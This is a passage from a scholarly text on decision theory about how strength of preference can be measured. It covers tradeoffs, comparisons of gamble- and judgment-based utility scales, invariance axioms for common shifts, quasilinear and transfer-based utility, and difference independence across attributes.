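Baccelli and Mongin accept Luce and Raiffa's argument. They ask whether each of Suppes's methods involves genuine choices and whether it reveals differences in preference. They conclude that gambles involve genuine choices but don't reveal differences in preference. Choices without risk, above all exchanges of owned items, do both, they argue, because the axioms for such exchanges are about differences from the start. The speakers cast doubt on this contrast. In an exchange we observe a choice between collections, and the axioms for differences apply to it only if collections are worth the sum of their parts. Suppes and Winet themselves compared complementarity in exchanges to a special utility of gambling in gambles. A defender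 of exchanges can choose unrelated items, but a defender of gambles can likewise look for people who are neutral toward risk.

### The most one would pay

Suppes and Winet also described a method that uses money. Jones owns y and w, and prefers x to y and z to w. If he would pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace w with z, then (x,y) ranks at least as high as (z,w). The same method works with hours of labor, or with anything else that is always good or always bad to have more of.

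They expected the objection that this measures utility in money, and replied that utility need not be proportional to money. If Jones would pay $100 for each of two successive improvements that he finds equal, he may be willing to pay only $180 for both together, because the second $100 would be harder to spare. The $180 is less than the sum of the separate payments, but the payments still correctly rank the two single improvements as equal and the combined one as larger.

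The method fails if a dollar is worth more with one alternative than with another. By the doctor's numbers, getting San Francisco instead of Boston is an improvement of 40 points, and so is getting Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor. Suppose rents are higher in San Francisco, so that giving up $1,000 a year loses her 2 points there but only 1 point in Los Angeles. She would then pay up to $20,000 a year for the first improvement and up to $40,000 a year for the second, although she values the two improvements equally.

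Baccelli and Mongin make a related objection. Once money is involved, the alternatives are combinations of an item and a sum of money, and the person must rank sums of money the same way whichever item comes with them. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The doctor satisfies it, since she prefers more money to less in every city, but we would still draw the wrong conclusion from her payments. Giving up a given sum must also matter equally to the person whichever item comes with it. Baccelli and Mongin also note that preferences must be continuous, or there may be no sum that exactly makes up for an exchange.

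### Tradeoffs against another attribute

Wakker (1988), in *Derived Strengths of Preference Relations on Coordinates*, extends the idea of a matching sacrifice to alternatives with several attributes. Suppose the doctor compares jobs that differ in city and salary. She prefers San Francisco at 90 thousand to Boston at 110 thousand, but Ann Arbor at 110 thousand to Chicago at 90 thousand. In both cases the better city pays 20 thousand less, but only the improvement from Boston to San Francisco is large enough to make up for the loss.

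In general, (x,y) ranks at least as high as (z,w) if there are levels p and q of the other attributes such that

(x,p) ≽ (y,q) and (w,q) ≽ (z,p).

If v₁ + v₂ represents the doctor's ranking of jobs, the two preferences imply

v₁(x) − v₁(y) ≥ v₂(q) − v₂(p) ≥ v₁(z) − v₁(w),

so the difference in salary separates the two improvements. This is a direct answer to Machina, since the doctor only ever says which of two jobs she prefers. Wakker (1984) takes the same position, allowing that people may have strengths of preference but treating only their simple preferences as observable.

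Her answers might still contradict each other. Suppose she also prefers Chicago at 60 thousand to Ann Arbor at 70 thousand, but prefers Boston at 70 thousand to San Francisco at 60 thousand, perhaps because she couldn't live decently in San Francisco on 60. These choices imply that (Chicago, Ann Arbor) is the bigger improvement, while her earlier ones implied that (San Francisco, Boston) is. Wakker proves that if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and at least two attributes matter, then a sum of continuous functions, one for each attribute, represents the preferences if and only if no such contradictions occur. The attributes must vary without gaps, so the theorem suits commuting time and salary better than a list of five cities.

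Wakker (1984) applies the same idea to bets on a horse race, treating each possible winner as an attribute with its own payoff. Strengths of preference for money derived from one horse must agree with those derived from any other. For complete, transitive and continuous preferences, this agreement holds exactly when the person maximizes expected utility with some subjective probabilities. No horse needs to have a one-half chance of winning, so the experimenter doesn't have to find a suitable coin or die.

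Consistent tradeoffs yield a scale, but it may differ from the scale of judged differences. Smith and Dyer return to the person who values a life by quality of health × √years × u(consumption), where quality runs from 0.2 to 1. With years and consumption fixed, the person judges 0.6 to be the midpoint, because value rises in proportion to quality. But an analyst who wants a sum over attributes has to find the midpoint by tradeoffs. The person must be willing to give up the same number of years to go from 0.2 to the midpoint as to go from there to 1. Starting from a life of 50 years, the answer is about 0.447 and the sacrifice is 40 years:

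- 50 years at 0.2 are as good as 10 years at 0.447.
- 50 years at 0.447 are as good as 10 years at 1.

Both midpoints are valid. With consumption held at a level where u equals 1, giving up the 40 years lowers value by about 1.75 points when quality is 0.447 and by about 3.91 points when it is 1. So the same number of years offsets two quality improvements of different sizes. The person's tradeoffs are still consistent, because the logarithm of the value is a sum, and 0.447 is halfway between 0.2 and 1 on a logarithmic scale.

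Smith and Dyer warn that analysts easily mix up the two questions. When asked for a midpoint, people tend to ignore the other attribute and answer 0.6. An analyst who builds a sum from such answers may rank lives in the wrong order. The correct question is also hard to answer, because the person must find the midpoint and the number of years at the same time.

### Do judged and chosen differences agree?

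Since each reading depends on its own assumption, we can test the assumptions by comparing the scales. If two methods give the same scale, the simplest explanation is that both assumptions are roughly true, because otherwise their errors would have to be about the same. If the scales differ, at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which without further evidence. A disagreement doesn't show that judgments of pairs are meaningless.

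Barron, von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1984), in *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions*, compare value functions based on judged strength of preference with utility functions based on gambles, for outcomes with several attributes. They derive the possible mathematical relationships between the two and use data from a 1977 study by Fischer to show differences in behavior. The form of each function restricts how they can be related. Suppose value is a sum over attributes, while 1 plus some positive multiple of gamble utility is a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of the product is also a sum over attributes, and both sums rank the outcomes in the same order. Since such a sum is unique except for its zero and unit, gamble utility must be an exponential function of value.

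Studies of that period analyzed gambles with expected utility, which may have caused part of the disagreement. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) point out that utilities measured from gambles by different methods differed from each other about as much as they differed from utilities based on judged differences. They therefore also used prospect theory, in which people weight outcomes by transformed probabilities.

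They recruited 50 economics students near Paris and excluded three who gave erratic answers. The first method applied tradeoffs to gambles. A computer program looked for the amount t₁ that made a one-third chance of t₁, and otherwise 1,000 francs, as good as a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000. (A dollar was worth about 6 francs.) It then put t₁ in place of the 5,000 and looked for t₂, and so on up to t₆. If π is the weight that a student gives to a probability of one third, each step satisfies

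π[u(tᵢ) − u(tᵢ₋₁)] = (1 − π)[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The right-hand side is always the same, so the six steps are equal in utility whatever π is. In the second method, which involved no gambles, the students judged which amount improved on t₁ as much as t₁ improved on 5,000 francs, and continued upward in the same way. The table gives the average amounts in francs, with utility set to 0 at 5,000 francs and 1 at t₆.

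| Utility | From gambles | From judgments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 | None, by design |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 | 4% |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 | 6% |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 | 7% |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 | 9% |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 | 12% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211. With both methods, the students needed larger and larger increases in money for equal improvements, so utility was not proportional to money.

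The students might have used the same rule of thumb in both tasks. To check, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of them for the sure amounts that were as good as some gambles. The resulting utilities agreed with the other two scales when the better prize had a probability of one third, but not when it had a probability of two thirds. On average, the students considered 13,329 francs as good as a gamble that paid t₆ with probability two thirds and 5,000 francs otherwise. Under expected utility, this amount has a utility of 2/3, but the tradeoffs had assigned that utility to 18,023 francs. Earlier studies had found that people treat a probability of two thirds as if it were about 0.51. With this weight, 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.51 and the disagreement is no longer significant.

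The correction is more convincing because the researchers took the weight from earlier studies instead of fitting it to their own data. It shows why a disagreement between gambles and judgments is poor evidence against judgments, since the analysis of the gambles may be wrong. But the evidence for agreement is weaker than the tests suggest. After the first step, the judged amounts were always higher on average, and the gap grew. This could be chance, because each answer depended on the one before, so an early error would carry over. With 47 students, the experiment could detect a gap of about 4,700 francs at a utility of 2/3, but the gap of 1,245 francs between gambles and judgments may have been too small to detect. The averages are also a poor guide to individuals, whose answers were too noisy to analyze separately. And the gambles were hypothetical, because utility is close to linear for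 sums small enough to pay out.

Abdellaoui and colleagues cite similar evidence from health, a 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder that compared judgments with gambles about the percentage of time spent with migraine. Analyzing the gambles with prospect theory again made the two scales similar.

### What a slider measures

Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond choice*, asked for judgments and choices at the same time. In 2009, 138 people at the University of East Anglia each made 100 choices between two lotteries, and one choice per person counted for real money. They chose by moving a slider toward the lottery they preferred, and moved it further if they thought that lottery was much better. The slider's labels ran from "slightly better" to "very much better." Only the direction affected their payment, so they had no financial reason to be accurate about how far they moved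 it.

The judgments were far from random. In 20 of the choices one lottery was clearly better, for instance because it offered the same chance of a bigger prize. One group compared a 15 percent chance of £15 with the same chance of £16 and, in another choice, with the same chance of £25. Of these people, 35 judged the advantage greater for £25 than for £16, 32 put both advantages in the same category, and one judged it smaller for £25.

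But some of the judgments violated separability, because two bets changed places when the alternative to both changed. The researchers had people compare these bets with sure amounts of money. On their scale, 1 is the strongest preference for the sure amount and 8 the strongest preference for the bet. The averages for one group of 69 were:

| Sure amount | 25% chance of £40 | 90% chance of £10 |
|---|---|---|
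| £8 | 4.02 | 3.69 |
| £4 | 4.77 | 5.60 |

The riskier bet did better on average against a sure £8, and the safer bet did better against a sure £4. When the sure amount fell from £8 to £4, 52 of the 69 people moved toward the safer bet relative to the riskier one, and 10 moved the other way. The researchers suggest that this happens because a 90 percent chance of £10 is much like a sure amount, so people easily notice how the change from £8 to £4 affects the comparison. If so, a slider position reflects how easy two options are to compare as well as how much better one of them is.

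Other answers violated expected utility even where the choices didn't. In the same group, about nine in ten people preferred the safer lottery in each of these comparisons:

| Safer lottery | Riskier lottery | Preferred the safer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of £25 or £12 | 60% chance of £25 | 93% | 2.32 |
| £12 for certain | 20% chance of £25 | 91% | 3.03 |
| 50% chance of £12 | 10% chance of £25 | 90% | 3.61 |

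Here a lower score means a stronger preference for the safer lottery. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the difference in expected utility is 0.5u(12) − 0.1u(25) in the first and third rows and twice that in the second. Expected utility therefore predicts that the preference will be strongest in the second row and equal in the other two. The observed preference was strongest in the first row and weakest in the third. Anyone who uses gambles to measure strength of preference has to explain this pattern, either by giving up expected utility or by arguing that the slider measures something else.

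Some people may have used the slider to report how sure they were of their choice rather than how strongly they preferred it. Of the 13,800 slider positions, 1,359 were at the very end of the scale, and almost two thirds of these came from choices in which one lottery was clearly better. Twelve people rated a 15 percent chance of £16 as "very much better" than a 15 percent chance of £15. It is hard to believe that they cared so much about a small chance of an extra pound, so they were probably reporting their confidence. In later studies, Butler and colleagues found that explaining the distinction beforehand helped in such cases, but strength of preference and confidence remained highly correlated in other choices.

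The same confusion affects attempts to infer strength of preference from how often people choose one option over another. In the 1960s the statistician Leonard Savage gave an example, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, but leans slightly toward the pony. He also can't decide between the pony and a better bicycle, but leans slightly toward the bicycle. Yet he always takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If choice frequencies measured differences in utility, two small differences would add up to a large one. The boy is certain about the bicycles because they are easy to compare, even if the difference between them is small.

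Gerasimou describes a 2017 model by Echenique and Saito that links shorter response times to bigger differences in utility, and generalizes it to ratings, payments and other measures. Researchers can use the generalized condition to test whether a finite set of choices and measurements fits some consistent ranking of improvements, without assuming that improvements add. But even measurements that pass this test may not reflect how much better one option is than another. The boy would presumably choose between the bicycles quickly, so response times could exaggerate the difference just as choice frequencies do.

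Measuring strength of preference in money rather than with a slider provides natural units and lets researchers pay people according to their answers. Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014) tried this with pairs of risky prospects in *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money*. Even after extensive efforts to improve the method, the sums were systematically too high compared with the same people's later choices. An error that inflated every sum in the same proportion would not change the ranking of improvements, but one that inflated some sums more than others could reverse it.

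## Adding the same amount to every alternative

Money is a good unit for measuring improvements only if a given sum counts the same at every level of wealth. To examine this assumption, we need alternatives we can add amounts to, such as sums of money or bundles of goods. A common shift adds the same amount t to every alternative in a comparison.

The strong form of invariance says that a common shift makes no difference to an improvement. For all x, y and t,

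(x+t, y+t) ~* (x,y).

An extra $100 is then the same improvement whether a person starts with nothing or with a million dollars. The weak form says only that the ranking of two pairs survives the shift:

(x,y) ≽* (z,w) exactly when (x+t, y+t) ≽* (z+t, w+t).

Under the weak form, an extra $100 can be worth less to a richer person, as long as adding the same amount to every alternative doesn't change how improvements rank against each other. The strong form implies the weak form, because it ranks each pair equal to the pair obtained by adding the same amount to both of its alternatives.

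Some ordinary rankings violate both. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the number of dollars she has. Going from nothing to $100 raises her utility by 10, and going from $100 to $256 raises it by 6, so the first improvement is bigger. If all four amounts increase by $100, the first improvement, from $100 to $200, raises her utility by about 4.14, and the second, from $200 to $356, raises it by about 4.73, so the second is now bigger. The first improvement shrinks more because it started at zero, where the square root rises most steeply.

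### The strong form makes every unit count the same

Suppose that the differences of a continuous, increasing function u represent the ranking of pairs. The strong form then requires u(x+t) − u(y+t) = u(x) − u(y). If we choose the zero of the scale so that u(0) = 0 and set y = 0, this becomes

u(x+t) = u(x) + u(t),

which mathematicians call Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that n units are worth n times as much as one unit, and that each of n equal parts of a unit is worth u(1)/n. So u(x) = ax for every fraction x, where a = u(1), and continuity extends this to all other amounts. Without the choice of zero, u(x) = ax + b.

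The same equation holds for bundles. A bundle of three apples and two loaves is the sum of a bundle with only the apples and a bundle with only the loaves, so its utility is the sum of theirs. Each part is linear, as before, which gives

u(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

This utility is additive across attributes, but it implies odd preferences. A person who would give up two apples for a loaf when she has plenty of apples would also do so when she has only two left.

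The argument also works for scales other than money. Harvey and Østerdal (2006), in *Cardinal Scales for Public Health Evaluation*, consider a health-quality score that ranks states of health correctly. If equal differences in the score always count as equal changes, and both the score and the person's own utility vary without gaps, then the score itself is a difference representation. They also defend the need to compare changes from different starting points. A society needs such comparisons, even if a single patient may not, because its health policies affect people who start from different states of health.

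In their model, such a society must be indifferent between two people at 0.5 and one person at 0.2 with another at 0.8 if it accepts the strong form, gives everyone equal weight and counts equal differences in the score equally. A society that prefers the equal distribution has to reject the strong form for this score.

### The weak form adds the exponential scales

To see what the weak form implies, fix t and let v(x) = u(x+t). By the weak form, differences in v rank pairs exactly as differences in u do. Since a difference representation is unique except for its zero and unit, there are numbers α(t) > 0 and β(t) such that

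u(x+t) = α(t)u(x) + β(t).

Again let u(0) = 0. Setting x = 0 shows that β(t) = u(t), so

u(x+t) = α(t)u(x) + u(t).

Exchanging x and t doesn't change the left side, so it can't change the right side either:

α(t)u(x) + u(t) = α(x)u(t) + u(x).

Rearranging gives [α(t) − 1]/u(t) = [α(x) − 1]/u(x) whenever x and t are not zero. The ratio is therefore a constant k, and α(x) = 1 + k·u(x).

If k is zero, α is always 1 and we are back to the strong form. If not, we can substitute the equation for u(x+t):

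α(x+t) = 1 + k[α(t)u(x) + u(t)] = α(t)[1 + k·u(x)] = α(t)α(x).

A positive continuous function that turns sums into products in this way is an exponential, α(x) = e^(γx). Solving for u gives

u(x) = c(e^(γx) − 1)/γ, with c > 0.

As γ approaches zero, this approaches the linear function cx. So under the weak form, u is either linear or exponential. Each extra unit adds more utility than the one before if γ is positive, and less if γ is negative. *Homomorphisms from Functional Equations* (2014) gives the same solutions for the Goldie equation, which is more general.

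Suppose utility is exponential, with u(x) = 100(1 − 2^(−x/100)), so that every extra $100 halves the remaining distance to 100. Having $100 instead of nothing is worth 50, and having $256 instead of $100 is worth about 33. After we add $100 to all four amounts, the improvements are worth 25 and about 16.5. Adding $100 halves every difference, which keeps them in the same order, so the weak form holds. The strong form fails because the first $100 is worth twice as much as the second.

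An analyst can check the weak form by asking for midpoints. If m is midway between x and y in pair preference, then m + t must be midway between x + t and y + t. *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* proves that only linear and exponential scales have this property. According to the 2014 paper, this result has been "proved and reproved many times". The job seeker whose utility is the square root of salary puts the midpoint between 40 and 120 thousand at 74.6 thousand. If we add 100 thousand to both salaries, the weak form requires a midpoint of 174.6 thousand, but hers is about 177.7 thousand.

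### When is either form reasonable?

The strong form contradicts diminishing marginal value. It requires equal improvements to come from equal increases in money, but the students near Paris needed larger and larger increases.

The weak form fits the students' average answers better. An exponential scale on which the value of an extra franc halves with every 21,000 francs reproduces those answers to within 200 francs. But the square root, which violates the weak form, comes within 500 francs with no adjustable parameter. The answers can't show whether the weak form holds, because nobody asked the students the same question again with a fixed sum added to every amount.

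For small changes, the strong form can still be a good approximation. On the square-root scale, the midpoint between $10,000 and $10,100 is only about six cents below the arithmetic mean. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, defend treating axioms as approximations. They show for several theories of choice that if an axiom nearly holds, some utility that satisfies it exactly is close to the person's own. Several of their proofs use results on the stability of equations like Cauchy's. For Cauchy's equation, if u(x+t) never differs from u(x) + u(t) by more than some ε, a linear function stays within ε of u everywhere.

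But the condition has to hold for all amounts, and the square root doesn't meet it. The square roots of two separate sums of $10,000 add up to 200, but the square root of $20,000 is only about 141, and the gap grows with the sums. A linear scale may therefore be accurate for comparing small raises but badly wrong for comparing careers.

The weak form allows diminishing marginal value, but only in a rigid pattern. On the exponential scale above, utility never reaches 100, and the first $100 provides 50. So having $100 instead of nothing is a bigger improvement than having a billion dollars instead of $100. By the weak form, the same is true from any starting point, so someone with $10,000 would have to find the next $100 a bigger improvement than any further gain after that. The comparison would be less absurd if it took a million dollars to halve the value of a further dollar, but the scale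 would then be almost linear over a few hundred dollars. No single exponential scale can make value diminish noticeably over hundreds of dollars and still leave much to gain from thousands.

A similar problem arises with gambles. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is just as good as the gamble. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) reports that linear and exponential utilities are essentially the only ones for which adding t to every prize always raises the certainty equivalent by t. A person with exponential utility is just as cautious about a given gamble when rich as when poor, and *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) gives this as the main reason many consider such utility unrealistic.

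*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that the same result holds when a gamble with an average of zero replaces the sure sum t. Suppose people maximize expected utility and prefer more money to less. If adding an independent gamble of this kind to both options never changes their ranking, their utility must be linear or exponential.

Perhaps we should multiply amounts instead of adding to them. Weber's law, by which people notice proportional changes, suggests this, and Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, uses it to argue that attitudes to risk depend on proportions of wealth. For positive amounts, taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the earlier proofs carry over. If multiplying both members of a pair by the same number never changes the improvement, u is a logarithm. If it can change improvements but never reorders them, u can also be a power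 of the amount, such as the square root. For example, multiplying the original four amounts by 4 doubles both differences between square roots, from 10 and 6 to 20 and 12. The square root therefore passes the test for common proportions, though it fails the test for common sums.

### A shift axiom for single alternatives

We can also impose invariance on simple preference:

x ≽ y exactly when x+t ≽ y+t.

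For sums of money alone, this condition is very weak, since everyone who prefers more money to less satisfies it, including the person with square-root utility. It is much stronger for bundles. If the ranking is continuous and stays the same when any bundle is added to both alternatives, then a weighted sum of quantities represents it. Continuity matters. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) gives the example of ranking pairs of whole numbers as a dictionary orders words, which survives every shift although no weighted sum represents it. Even when a weighted sum represents simple preference, so does its exponential, which ranks the improvements differently.

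Economists more often apply the axiom to money alone and leave the other goods unchanged. Let (a,m) be an item a together with a sum of money m. The axiom then says that

(a,m) ≽ (b,n) exactly when (a,m+t) ≽ (b,n+t).

Choose one item b as a standard. For every other item a, let v(a) be the sum that makes (b,v(a)) as good as (a,0), assuming that there is one. By the axiom, (a,m) is as good as (b,v(a)+m). We can therefore compare any two combinations by converting both into the standard item and seeing which comes with more money, which gives

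u(a,m) = v(a) + m.

Economists call such a utility quasilinear. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (2019), which writes payments with a minus sign, notes that adding a constant to a quasilinear utility gives another quasilinear utility for the same preference. The unit of utility is fixed, because it equals one unit of money.

The doctor for whom money matters more in San Francisco violates this axiom. Recall that $1,000 a year is worth 2 points to her in San Francisco and 1 in Los Angeles, and suppose that her values for the two cities, 100 and 40, assume a salary of 100 thousand. She then makes these choices:

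- She chooses San Francisco at 72 thousand over Los Angeles at 100 (44 points against 40).
- She chooses Los Angeles at 80 thousand over San Francisco at 58 (20 points against 16).

The choices form no cycle, so they pass an ordinary test of consistency. But subtracting 20 thousand from both salaries in the first choice gives a preference for San Francisco at 52 over Los Angeles at 80. Combined with the second choice, this ranks San Francisco at 52 above San Francisco at 58, although she prefers more money.

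In this kind of test, we add every shifted copy of the observed choices and look for a cycle. Caradonna and Chambers prove that if there is no cycle, and the order in which we apply the shifts makes no difference, then some complete and transitive ranking fits the choices and satisfies the axiom. Freer and Martinelli (2021), in *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, develop a related test for choices from budgets, treating adding and multiplying as two cases of the same kind of axiom.

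The method can also predict choices. In another example from Caradonna and Chambers, someone prefers an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana tomorrow. If a common delay never changes her ranking, she must also prefer an apple today to a banana today. Otherwise the banana would be at least as good as the apple today, and therefore also tomorrow and in two days, and her preferences would form a cycle.

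Another observable consequence of quasilinear utility is that the most a person would pay for an item equals the least she would accept to give it up, since both equal the difference in v. Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Tradeoffs*, cites studies in which many people demanded much more to give something up than they would pay for it. One explanation is that what people can afford depends on what they have. In Harvey's example, a more prosperous society would typically accept a cost for cleaner air that a poorer one would refuse.

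### A utility scale from transfers

The construction of quasilinear utility did not use the person's comparisons of pairs. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that it doesn't depend on money either. Instead of adding a sum of money, the paper uses a family of transfers φₜ, each of which turns one alternative into another. The transfer φ₀ changes nothing, and applying φₛ after φₜ has the same effect as applying φₛ₊ₜ. Adding t loaves to a bundle is a transfer, and so is multiplying everything in the bundle by eᵗ, because eˢ × eᵗ = eˢ⁺ᵗ. A large transfer may be impossible for some alternatives, for instance if it would take away more loaves than the bundle contains.

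They impose two axioms on simple preference:

- Invariance: x ≽ y exactly when φₜ(x) ≽ φₜ(y).
- Monotonicity: φₜ(x) is at least as good as x exactly when t is at least zero.

For smooth preferences over alternatives with at least two continuous dimensions, these axioms yield a utility function such that

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t,

and only the zero of this function is free. To find the difference between x and y, we look for the transfer that makes x exactly as good as y. If no single transfer is large enough, we can use several, moving between equally good alternatives along the way. The theorem guarantees that the amounts always add up to the same total. Shapley's construction relied on the person's own judgments to find equal steps, but here the transfer supplies them.

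Differences in this utility automatically satisfy the strong form with φₜ in place of adding t, because

u(φₜ(x)) − u(φₜ(y)) = u(x) − u(y).

The second half of the theorem is that every smooth utility function that represents the preference has some transfer as its unit. Suppose a person likes red and green apples equally and cares only about the total. Each transfer below satisfies both axioms and changes the numbers of red and green apples so that the total rises as described.

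| Effect of one unit of transfer | Utility | 4 apples instead of 1 | 16 apples instead of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one apple to the total | Total | 3 | 7 |
| Adds 1 to the square root of the total | Square root of the total | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplies the total by e, about 2.72 | Logarithm of the total | 1.39 | 0.58 |

The simple preference is the same in every row, but the second improvement is bigger than the first in the top row, equal to it in the middle row and smaller in the bottom row. The two axioms permit the transfer in the middle row just as they permit the others, though its only apparent purpose is to obtain the square root.

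The choice of transfer also matters when a planner adds up several people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines reply to Frisch's doubts about a common unit for different people. They call transfers objective because we can define them without knowing anyone's preferences, and they consider utilities comparable between people if the same transfer is the unit for everyone.

Caradonna and Raines apply this to lotteries. If the transfer moves a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best, the comparable utilities are expected utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. If it instead multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor, the comparable utilities are the logarithms of those expected utilities. Suppose one policy gives two people expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.4. The first policy has the larger sum (0.9 against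 0.8), but the second has the larger sum of logarithms, since 0.4 × 0.4 is greater than 0.8 × 0.1. For sufficiently varied groups, Caradonna and Raines show that every other common unit combines these two kinds of transfer. This narrows the options considerably, but a planner still needs another reason to choose among them.

A difference of 3 on the first apple scale means that one apple with three more added is as good to the person as four apples. It doesn't follow that she finds getting 16 apples instead of 9 a bigger improvement than getting 4 instead of 1. Caradonna and Raines write that theirs is "not a positive theory of utility" and that they don't claim to measure what people feel.

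We still need the person's own ranking of pairs. Suppose that differences in a continuous function w represent this ranking, and that the ranking satisfies the strong form for a particular transfer. Then w(φₜ(x)) − w(x) is the same for every x. This difference adds up as transfers accumulate, so by Cauchy's equation it is proportional to t. So w equals au + b, where u is the utility that the transfer supplies, and differences in u correctly represent her judgments. If she finds 4 apples instead of 1 and 16 instead of 9 equal improvements, neither adding apples nor multiplying them gives a utility whose differences represent her judgments, however natural those operations seem.

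## Changing one attribute while the others stay fixed

A common shift makes the same change to every alternative. Difference independence instead concerns a change in a single attribute, and requires the improvement to be the same whatever the fixed levels of the other attributes. Suppose jobs differ in city and salary. If city is difference independent of salary, getting San Francisco instead of Boston is as big an improvement at 60 thousand a year as at 120 thousand. For two attributes, the condition is that for all levels x₁, y₁, x₂ and y₂,

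((x₁,x₂), (y₁,x₂)) ~* ((x₁,y₂), (y₁,y₂)).

If v is a difference representation, this means that v(x₁,x₂) − v(y₁,x₂) does not depend on x₂. It follows that v is a sum. Choose any level of each attribute as a reference and call it 0. Then

v(x₁,x₂) − v(0,x₂) = v(x₁,0) − v(0,0),

which we can rearrange as

v(x₁,x₂) = [v(x₁,0) − v(0,0)] + v(0,x₂).

The bracket depends only on x₁ and the last term only on x₂. Conversely, if v is a sum of such terms, the x₂ term cancels from every difference in which x₂ stays fixed. So given a difference representation, difference independence is equivalent to additivity across two attributes. The proof adds no continuity or solvability assumption, so it works even with only two cities and two salaries.

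The condition is also symmetric between the two attributes. Crossover turns the tie above into ((x₁,x₂), (x₁,y₂)) ~* ((y₁,x₂), (y₁,y₂)), so if the improvement from a better city doesn't depend on salary, the improvement from a raise doesn't depend on the city.

With three attributes, the same proof separates only one of them from the rest. Suppose someone values a job by

points for location + weeks of vacation × travel budget in thousands.

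Location is difference independent of the other two attributes, so it has its own term. But an extra week of vacation adds 2 points if the travel budget is 2 thousand and 5 points if it is 5 thousand, so vacation and travel can't have separate terms.

### What simple preference contributes

The missing condition, preferential independence, concerns simple preference. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of alternatives that differ only within the group doesn't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Adams and Fagot (1959), in *A model of riskless choice*, give the example of Alice, who can choose a Ford coupé in blue or yellow, as a convertible or a hardtop. If she would prefer yellow for a convertible but blue for a hardtop, color is not preferentially independent of the type of car.

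Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. The job seeker whose value for vacation depends on her travel budget violates this condition. She would give up 3 points of location for an extra week of vacation if her budget is 5 thousand, but not if it is 2 thousand. Testing each attribute separately would not reveal the violation, because she always prefers a better location, a longer vacation and a larger budget.

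Gerard Debreu showed in 1960 that if preferences are continuous and at least three attributes matter, some sum of one function per attribute represents simple preference exactly when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. For two attributes, the corresponding requirement is the Thomsen condition. Any other sum that represents the same ranking differs only in its zero and unit.

But increasing transformations of the sum represent simple preference equally well, including those that are not themselves sums. The person's judgments about pairs may match differences in one of these non-additive functions rather than differences in the sum.

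Dyer and Sarin therefore use three conditions. The attributes must be mutually preferentially independent, one attribute must be difference independent of the others, and difference consistency must link the two rankings. Given a difference representation of pair preference, the theorem yields one function, a sum over attributes, that represents both rankings. The theorem requires the strict reading of difference consistency, under which, of two levels, the preferred one must be a bigger improvement on the worst level. Beinat (1997) adopts this reading in *Multiattribute value function theory*.

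We can prove the theorem with a result about common shifts. By Debreu's theorem, some sum f represents simple preference. The difference representation v ranks alternatives in the same order, so v = φ(f) for some increasing function φ. Let a and b be the values that two levels of the difference independent attribute contribute to f, and let r be what the other attributes contribute. Difference independence requires

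φ(a + r) − φ(b + r)

to be the same for every r. This is the strong form of invariance under a common shift, with value in place of money. So φ must be linear, and v is itself a sum.

The proof also shows why one difference independent attribute is enough. Preferential independence already puts all the attributes on a common scale, so establishing how that scale relates to judged improvements in one attribute establishes it for all of them.

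### Half of an improvement in health

Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by quality × √years × u(consumption). This person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence but not difference independence, because the same improvement in health is worth more in a longer life.

That is why the midpoint of quality between 0.2 and 1 was 0.6 by judged improvement but about 0.447 by tradeoffs. For the person to give up the same number of years for each half of the improvement, the ratio of 0.2 to the midpoint must equal the ratio of the midpoint to 1, so the midpoint is √0.2. Starting from 45 years instead of 50 reduces the sacrifice for the whole improvement from 40 years to 36 but does not change the midpoint. For this person, judged midpoints are arithmetic means and tradeoff midpoints are geometric means, so the next midpoint up is 0.8 on the judged scale and about 0.67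 on the tradeoff scale.

Suppose the analyst adds up the judged answers anyway. He rescales quality as (q − 0.2)/0.8, which is 0 at q = 0.2 and 1 at full health. He rescales years as √(l/50), which is 0 at 0 years and 1 at 50 years. He weights the two scales equally. Consumption stays at a level where u equals 1.

| Life | True value | Scaled quality | Scaled years | Average of the scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
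| 2 years at quality 1.0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 12.5 years at quality 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 18 years at quality 0.8 | 3.39 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| 50 years at quality 0.4 | 2.83 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |

The person prefers 12.5 years at half quality to 2 years in full health, but the analyst's average ranks them the other way. A weight below about 0.32 on quality would correct this. But the person also prefers 18 years at 0.8 to 50 years at 0.4, and the weighted sum gives that ranking only if the weight on quality is above about 0.44. No weight meets both conditions, so the error lies in the scales, even though every midpoint the person gave was an accurate judgment of improvement.

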